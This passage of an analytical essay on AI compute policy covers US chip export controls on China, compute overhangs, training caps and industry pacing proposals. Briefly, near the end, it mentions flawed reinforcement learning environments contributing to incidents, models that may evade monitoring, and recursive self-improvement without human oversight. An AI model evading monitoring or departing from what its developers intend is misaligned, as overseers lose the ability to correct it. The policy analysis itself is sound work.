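Better algorithms are a second explanation. A company short of chips has more to gain from using them efficiently, and CSIS expects China to look for methods that make the American controls matter less. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that limits on the industry and Beijing's policy priorities have pushed Chinese developers toward other kinds of progress. Chinese developers also have the researchers to do this work. Time cites a Stanford analysis that found more than half of the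 researchers behind DeepSeek's R1 model had never left China to study or work. This talent would probably have existed without the controls. The chip shortage may have directed it toward efficiency, but American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing equipment and want efficiency too.

Open publication helps both American and Chinese developers, because researchers everywhere read the same papers. Sometimes the news that a method works is enough for others to reproduce it, as Davidson thinks happened with OpenAI's o1. Chinese developers' openness may have narrowed their gap with American companies less than it seems, because those companies can study DeepSeek's published methods and run them on more chips.

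Chip leakage is easier to quantify. If smuggled chips supply a third of China's compute, its compute disadvantage without them would be about 10 to 1, and the arithmetic above would give a lag of about 12 months instead of 10. Smuggling on that scale would have gained Chinese developers about two months. Rented compute could have gained them more if the amount is well above the bottom of the range.

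Concentration could explain the rest, since a country with a seventh of the compute can still give its best developer more than a seventh of what OpenAI uses. CSIS thought China could already assemble clusters of 100,000 chips, as large as the biggest American training clusters at the time of its analysis, though this would leave fewer chips for the rest of the economy.

These explanations overlap, and no one has measured how much each contributes. Ahmed attributes the growing pressure on Chinese developers to export controls, chip technology that is still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation. Because all three are acting at once, a wider gap in 2027 would not show which one caused it.

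### What the controls have cost

The most visible cost is lost sales. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in one quarter would be almost $10 billion a year, and *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company has left this revenue out of its forecast. The US government also loses the tariff, which would have been roughly $600 million on that quarter's sales. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, had long argued against giving up the Chinese market, calling it "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

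American policy is responsible for only part of the loss. Washington was willing to license H200s, but Beijing wouldn't let most of them in. At $25,000 each, $2.4 billion buys about 96,000 chips, so most of the 600,000 in Hong Kong must count toward other quarters' sales or remain unsold. Beijing now seems ready to accept less computing power in the short term so that Huawei has customers. This weakens the case, which could be argued before 2026, that China would keep buying American chips for as long as the US allowed it.

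The controls probably contributed to that choice, since a government that has repeatedly lost access to a supplier has good reason to develop its own, and each reversal in Washington makes American chips look less reliable. But China wanted self-sufficiency in chips before 2022, and Beijing's refusal came as Washington was loosening the rules, so loosening them again might not bring the market back. Chinese internet companies, facing growing demand for AI computing, took the H200s they could get, while Beijing's restrictions favored long-term independence.

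Relations with other countries have suffered too. The Diffusion Rule burdened most of the world, and after protests over it, the November rule burdened a smaller group. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS considers diversion likely there. It exempts many American-owned buyers in those countries, so a Malaysian cloud company may have to wait for a license while a local American competitor doesn't. Morrison Foerster also notes that BIS made contestable claims about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were legal, which could expose data center owners to penalties for business they thought was allowed.

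Many in Congress think the controls justify these drawbacks. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as protection for "America's lead in the AI race." Elsewhere, the concentration of compute can itself look like a problem. yam News says Washington's decisions directly shape the distribution of AI capacity and that the growing American share is making international imbalances worse. Strain with allies also matters because the controls depend on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory. In *The Compute Coalition* (2026), Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy see a narrow window for democracies to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. A coalition of democracies is harder to build if the United States treats its partners mainly as possible sources of leaks.

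### Reading a record with no comparison case

Chinese models narrowed the gap in test scores while the controls were in force, but this is weak evidence against the controls, because the gap might have closed completely without them. The early controls were also mild. Until late 2023, Chinese companies could buy the H800, which matched the H100's peak speed, and they kept training models on those chips for years afterwards. Chip controls take one to two years to affect models, so the models of 2024 and 2025 reflect several sets of rules.

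Comparing Chinese companies with one another would be more informative. If those with more smuggled or rented chips built better models, that would show how much compute matters, but the companies have good reason to hide how many of these chips they use.

The record contains even less evidence about growth. America's sevenfold lead over China in compute has had no visible effect on the two countries' relative growth rates, and theory suggests it shouldn't have yet. With the elasticity of 0.5 used earlier, seven times as many AI workers would raise output by only 1.7% if AI does 2% of the work, but by 75% if it does half.

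A rival that gets new models months late loses more output as growth rises, but the loss stays limited. If it gets every advance nine months late and can then use it fully, its output is at most 0.7% lower when AI adds 1 percentage point to growth, about 7% lower at 10 points, and about 17% lower at 28 points. As growth rises, limiting how widely a rival can use AI could therefore matter more than delaying its best model by months. The main public measure of the controls, the gap between the best American and Chinese models, tracks the delay, which may be the less important effect.

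This advantage depends on limiting how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. If they could run as many agents as they liked in foreign data centers, the shortage of chips at home would hardly limit their output. Two events in 2027 could provide better evidence. After the February deadline, Chinese companies may lose compute they now rent, which would show how much they had relied on it. If Beijing releases the H200s in Hong Kong, China's stock of compute would grow by roughly a third within months, and outsiders could see whether Chinese companies used the new chips to train better models or to run more copies of existing ones.

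## How limits on compute could slow or speed up takeoff

Export controls aim to slow a rival, but other limits on compute would slow everyone, to give people more time to make AI safe. A government could cap the size of training runs, require a license for runs above a threshold, or agree with other governments to pause. Sastry and colleagues list "changing the overall pace of AI progress" among the things compute policy might do. A limit of this kind could still make takeoff faster, depending on what developers do while it lasts and how it ends.

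### What builds up under a cap

A *compute overhang* is unused capacity to scale up AI that could produce a sudden jump once a limit ends or someone evades it. If governments capped training runs at today's largest size for two years, companies would still buy chips to run their existing models, and researchers would still improve algorithms. The stock of chips and the efficiency of algorithms have each roughly tripled every year. At those rates, the effective compute in the largest run would grow ninefold a year without the cap, or 81-fold in two years. With the cap, it would grow ninefold in two years, because only better algorithms could increase it.

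When the cap ends, developers own nine times as many chips as they did when it began, and their next training run can use all of them. They make a normal year's progress in one step and end up where they would have been without the cap. The world has had weaker AI for two years, but it has also missed the intermediate models, which might have revealed problems while those problems were still small.

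A real cap would probably leave a smaller backlog, because companies that couldn't train bigger models would have less reason to buy chips, and AI that could speed up research would arrive later. But companies would still want chips to serve customers, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Limiting how many chips factories make would avoid most of the problem, because nobody would have a stock of chips to use for training if the rules changed.

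### Gloor's two phases

Some people conclude from the overhang argument that faster progress now would slow takeoff later. Gloor (2023), in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, replies that this depends on when transformative AI arrives. He describes a "ramp-up" phase, in which training runs grow because developers spend more and each dollar buys more computing. This phase ends when the leading developer reaches the most it is willing to spend. After that, runs grow mainly because computing gets cheaper.

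If transformative AI arrives after the ramp-up, early spending will have used up the room for a sudden increase, so the overhang argument has some force. If it arrives during the ramp-up, developers can still spend much more, whether or not compute was capped earlier. In that case, faster progress now mostly brings dangerous AI sooner.

Spending on compute is still rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The company's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. At fourfold growth, Anthropic alone would be spending 1% of world output by about early 2029. If the AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast is right, transformative AI could well arrive during this ramp-up in spending, when Gloor thinks the overhang argument is weakest.

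Gloor says a cap would then make at most a slight difference to takeoff, but that claim may be too strong. Data centers take years to finance and build, so a company willing to spend nine times as much can't do so immediately. It could do so right after a two-year cap if it had kept buying chips during the cap to serve its customers.

Someone could accept Gloor's distinction and still think a cap would be worse than no cap, because of the harm it would do if transformative AI turned out to need far more compute. Gloor answers that imposing a cap too early would do less harm than imposing one too late. If transformative AI is more than a decade away, an early cap does little damage even if some models evade it, because those models aren't yet dangerous. If it is close, the harm from imposing a cap too late could not be undone.

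Gloor also responds to people who would save the slowdown until just before transformative AI, when safety research should be most useful. He argues that algorithms keep improving under even a perfect cap, so a cap can't hold developers at that point for long, and the only way to gain more time is to start earlier. He would let a panel of experts license runs above the cap that it judged safe and important.

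### A model in which pauses backfire

The online post *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* divides the room for AI progress into spending, hardware and software overhangs. In its model, capability is the sum of the progress developers have already made in each, measured in powers of ten. Takeoff begins when this sum reaches a fixed level, so if more of it has come from spending, less has come from software, and more software progress is still available at that point.

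Suppose takeoff begins after six more powers of ten of effective compute. Software could eventually supply eight and spending four, ignoring hardware improvements for simplicity. If spending supplies three of the first six, software supplies the other three and has five left for the takeoff itself. If spending supplies only one, software supplies five and has three left. The total left over is six either way, but takeoff is faster in the first case because AI researchers can use up software gains much faster than anyone can build data centers.

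Training on a larger scale also leaves developers with more computers to run the finished AI. In the post's model, spending 100 times as much on training lets developers run ten times as many AI researchers once training ends, and these find software improvements about three times as fast.

If developers use up the spending overhang three times as quickly before takeoff, the peak speed of takeoff rises from 24 to 52 powers of ten a year. Without the extra AI researchers, it rises only from 25.5 to 28. The author calls these figures illustrative. They are too high to believe, and the author chose several inputs arbitrarily and spent 33 hours on the exercise.

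The post warns against pausing work on software because a pause would leave more of the software overhang for later. Its reasoning supports a cap on training spending, though. If the cap lasted until takeoff, software would have to supply more of the required capability, and fewer AI researchers could start work at once. A cap that ended earlier would lose much of this benefit. One commenter objects that the spending overhang doubles every couple of years as the world makes more AI chips, rather than staying fixed. That would make a long cap riskier than the model implies.

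### How slower compute growth would delay AI

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what happens if compute itself grows more slowly. They use METR's time horizon, which in their model depends on training compute and algorithms. Progress in algorithms depends in turn on the compute available for experiments:

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute)

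Here γ (gamma) measures how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute, and λ/β is the growth models' measure of returns to research. If training and experimental compute both grow half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

In 2025, OpenAI projected that its compute growth would slow after about 2028. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that, with this slowdown, AI would reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. Reaching 80% would be delayed by seven years, because it happens later and more of the progress toward it falls in the slow period.

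Under the formula, the effect of a cap also depends heavily on what it covers. If λ/β is about 1, freezing the size of training runs while experiments keep growing would halve the growth of the time horizon, and freezing both would eventually stop that growth.

To check their theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share the same algorithms. A single slope relating compute to time horizon explained 91% of the variation, though gains leveled off somewhat among the largest models. They consider this result consistent with their theory but not decisive.

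The paper's biggest assumption is that researchers' labor, human or AI, doesn't limit progress. This rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. METR's estimate that AI has already sped up research at Anthropic is evidence against the assumption. If AI labor can make up for missing compute, a slowdown in chips would delay AI by less than the paper's estimate.

### Who catches up as training gets cheaper

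A cap would also affect developers unequally. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. More people can afford to train a model of a given ability (the *access effect*), and the same money buys a better model (the *performance effect*). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

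Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power per dollar of AI chips has doubled about every two years. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, the cost of training a given model falls about 4.2-fold a year. If a new ability costs $1 billion to train today, a company with $100 million could afford it in about 19 months, and a group with $1 million could afford it in under five years. By the time the company could afford it, $1 billion would buy ten times as much effective compute as it does today. The biggest spenders therefore reach each new ability first, including the dangerous ones, and others reach it later.

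The model assumes that everyone shares in the improvements and that budgets stay constant. In practice, the largest developers have raised their spending fastest and keep many of their algorithms secret, which widens their lead. Publishing an AI model's weights narrows that lead, because others can then use the model without paying to train it.

Pilz and colleagues point out that leading developers lose their advantage when performance reaches a ceiling, as it did years ago in recognizing handwritten digits. A cap on the size of training runs would create a similar ceiling. The largest developers could improve only through algorithms, while cheaper chips would let more companies afford a run of the permitted size. The cap would therefore shorten the head start that Pilz and colleagues hope leaders will use to build defenses, such as tools that find software vulnerabilities before weaker models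 can exploit them.

Better algorithms would also make a fixed compute cap less effective over time. To keep the same limit on AI ability, a regulator would have to lower a cap of 10^26 operations to about 10^25 within two years, which would bring many more developers under the rules.

### What a tenfold cost disadvantage means in months

Epoch AI has measured how quickly AI gets cheaper to use. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. If a country's firms must pay ten times as much as everyone else for the same AI work, they reach today's price after

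ln 10 / ln 13 ≈ 0.9 years

or about 11 months. This holds for a fixed level of ability. Firms elsewhere will have moved on to better models by then, and will still pay a tenth as much for whatever they use.

The delay changes with the rate of decline, which is fastest for new abilities. The last row of the table uses the estimate of training costs above.

| What gets cheaper | Yearly fall in cost | Delay from a tenfold disadvantage |
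|---|---|---|
| Running AI, average | 13-fold | 11 months |
| Running AI, when the ability is new | 75-fold | 6 months |
| Running AI, two years later | 4.7-fold | 18 months |
| Running AI on games | 7- to 10-fold | 12 to 14 months |
| Running AI on mathematics | 16- to 19-fold | 9 to 10 months |
| Training a model | 4.2-fold | 19 months |

Other estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research that found a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one mathematics test and a 3.2-fold yearly fall on another. The delay would be nine months at the first rate and two years at the second.

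The 13-fold figure is for the cost of running models, as TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) also explains, so it doesn't apply directly to training. In one of Epoch AI's examples, the cost of answering a science question fell from 30 cents to $0.0004 in under 18 months because OpenAI released a cheaper model. Customers got that saving without training anything, but a developer cut off from chips would have to pay for an entire training run before answering the first question. Running costs can also fall because competitors cut their prices, which doesn't make training cheaper.

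### Pacing proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic

In late 2026, the leaders of two AI companies called for slower progress. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human oversight. Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and wants to keep export controls.

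Those controls may give American companies a little time to slow down. If Chinese developers are nine months behind and keep up their pace, American companies could work at half speed for 18 months before losing the lead. They might have longer if Chinese progress depends on copying American models.

*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards worked before crossing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

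Raising the limit in steps would partly solve the overhang problem. In the two-year example, ending the cap allowed a ninefold jump. If regulators instead raised the limit in four equal steps, each would allow a jump of about 1.7-fold, with time to test the new models in between. But a company that skipped the steps would still get the whole jump at once.

Any such limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has suggested perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Companies would commit not to go below a given perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Unlike a cap on compute, a perplexity limit would account for better pretraining algorithms as well as bigger training runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at METR calling it "directionally much better than just compute" for this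 reason.

Kaplan welcomed the idea but listed three drawbacks, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text and doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, so it can rank models in the wrong order. GPT-4o and o1 predict text about equally well, but GPT-4o scores 127 on a measure of overall ability and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the less capable model first.

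Companies could also cheat with almost no downside by training a model in a way that worsens its perplexity but not its abilities. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would presumably be bad at predicting ordinary text. They think a perplexity limit would be good but that other pacing proposals are better.

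Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make AI depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning environments contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also track how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

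A perplexity limit could create an overhang too. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes Anthropic's concern that companies would look for better ways to train models while the limit was in place. They couldn't use those methods to go past the limit, but they could save them for when it was relaxed. Better methods would also let them reach the permitted level with fewer chips, leaving more for reinforcement learning.

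So far, these limits depend on companies keeping their word. Governments could enforce a cap on compute more directly. Sastry and colleagues discuss building chips so that only a limited number can work together, and requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. Neither measure would enforce a perplexity limit, because the same number of chips can produce models with very different perplexity.

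### What a year of delay is worth

The table shows what happens if a limit delays the start of takeoff by one year and changes nothing else. It assumes 2% growth without AI.

| Additional growth (points) | Output lost in each later year | Years until AI doubles output | One year as a share of that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 71 | 1% |
| 5 | 5% | 14.5 | 7% |
| 10 | 9% | 7.4 | 14% |
| 28 | 22% | 2.9 | 35% |

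A one-year delay reduces output more when growth is faster, but it always sets people back by less than a year, because the economy still grows by 2% during the delay. People reach each level of income about four months late with 1 percentage point of additional growth, and about 11 months late with 28. The benefit of the delay varies much more, since an extra year at the start adds about a third to the time governments have to watch AI change the economy and respond at 28 points, but adds little at 5 points, when they already have over a decade.

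In an intermediate takeoff, a cap on training would also reduce growth less at first. If growth is slow because firms take years to adopt AI, they can keep gaining from existing models while the cap lasts, as Furman suggested. For the same reason, a jump in capabilities when the cap ended would take years to reach most of the economy.

An AI company can use a better model for its own research as soon as it has one, so a jump in capability would affect that research almost immediately. If AI were close to automating the research when a two-year cap ended, a ninefold increase in effective compute could let a single training run produce a model that automates it. A delay is most valuable if takeoff would be explosive, but ending the limit all at once would also be most dangerous in that case.
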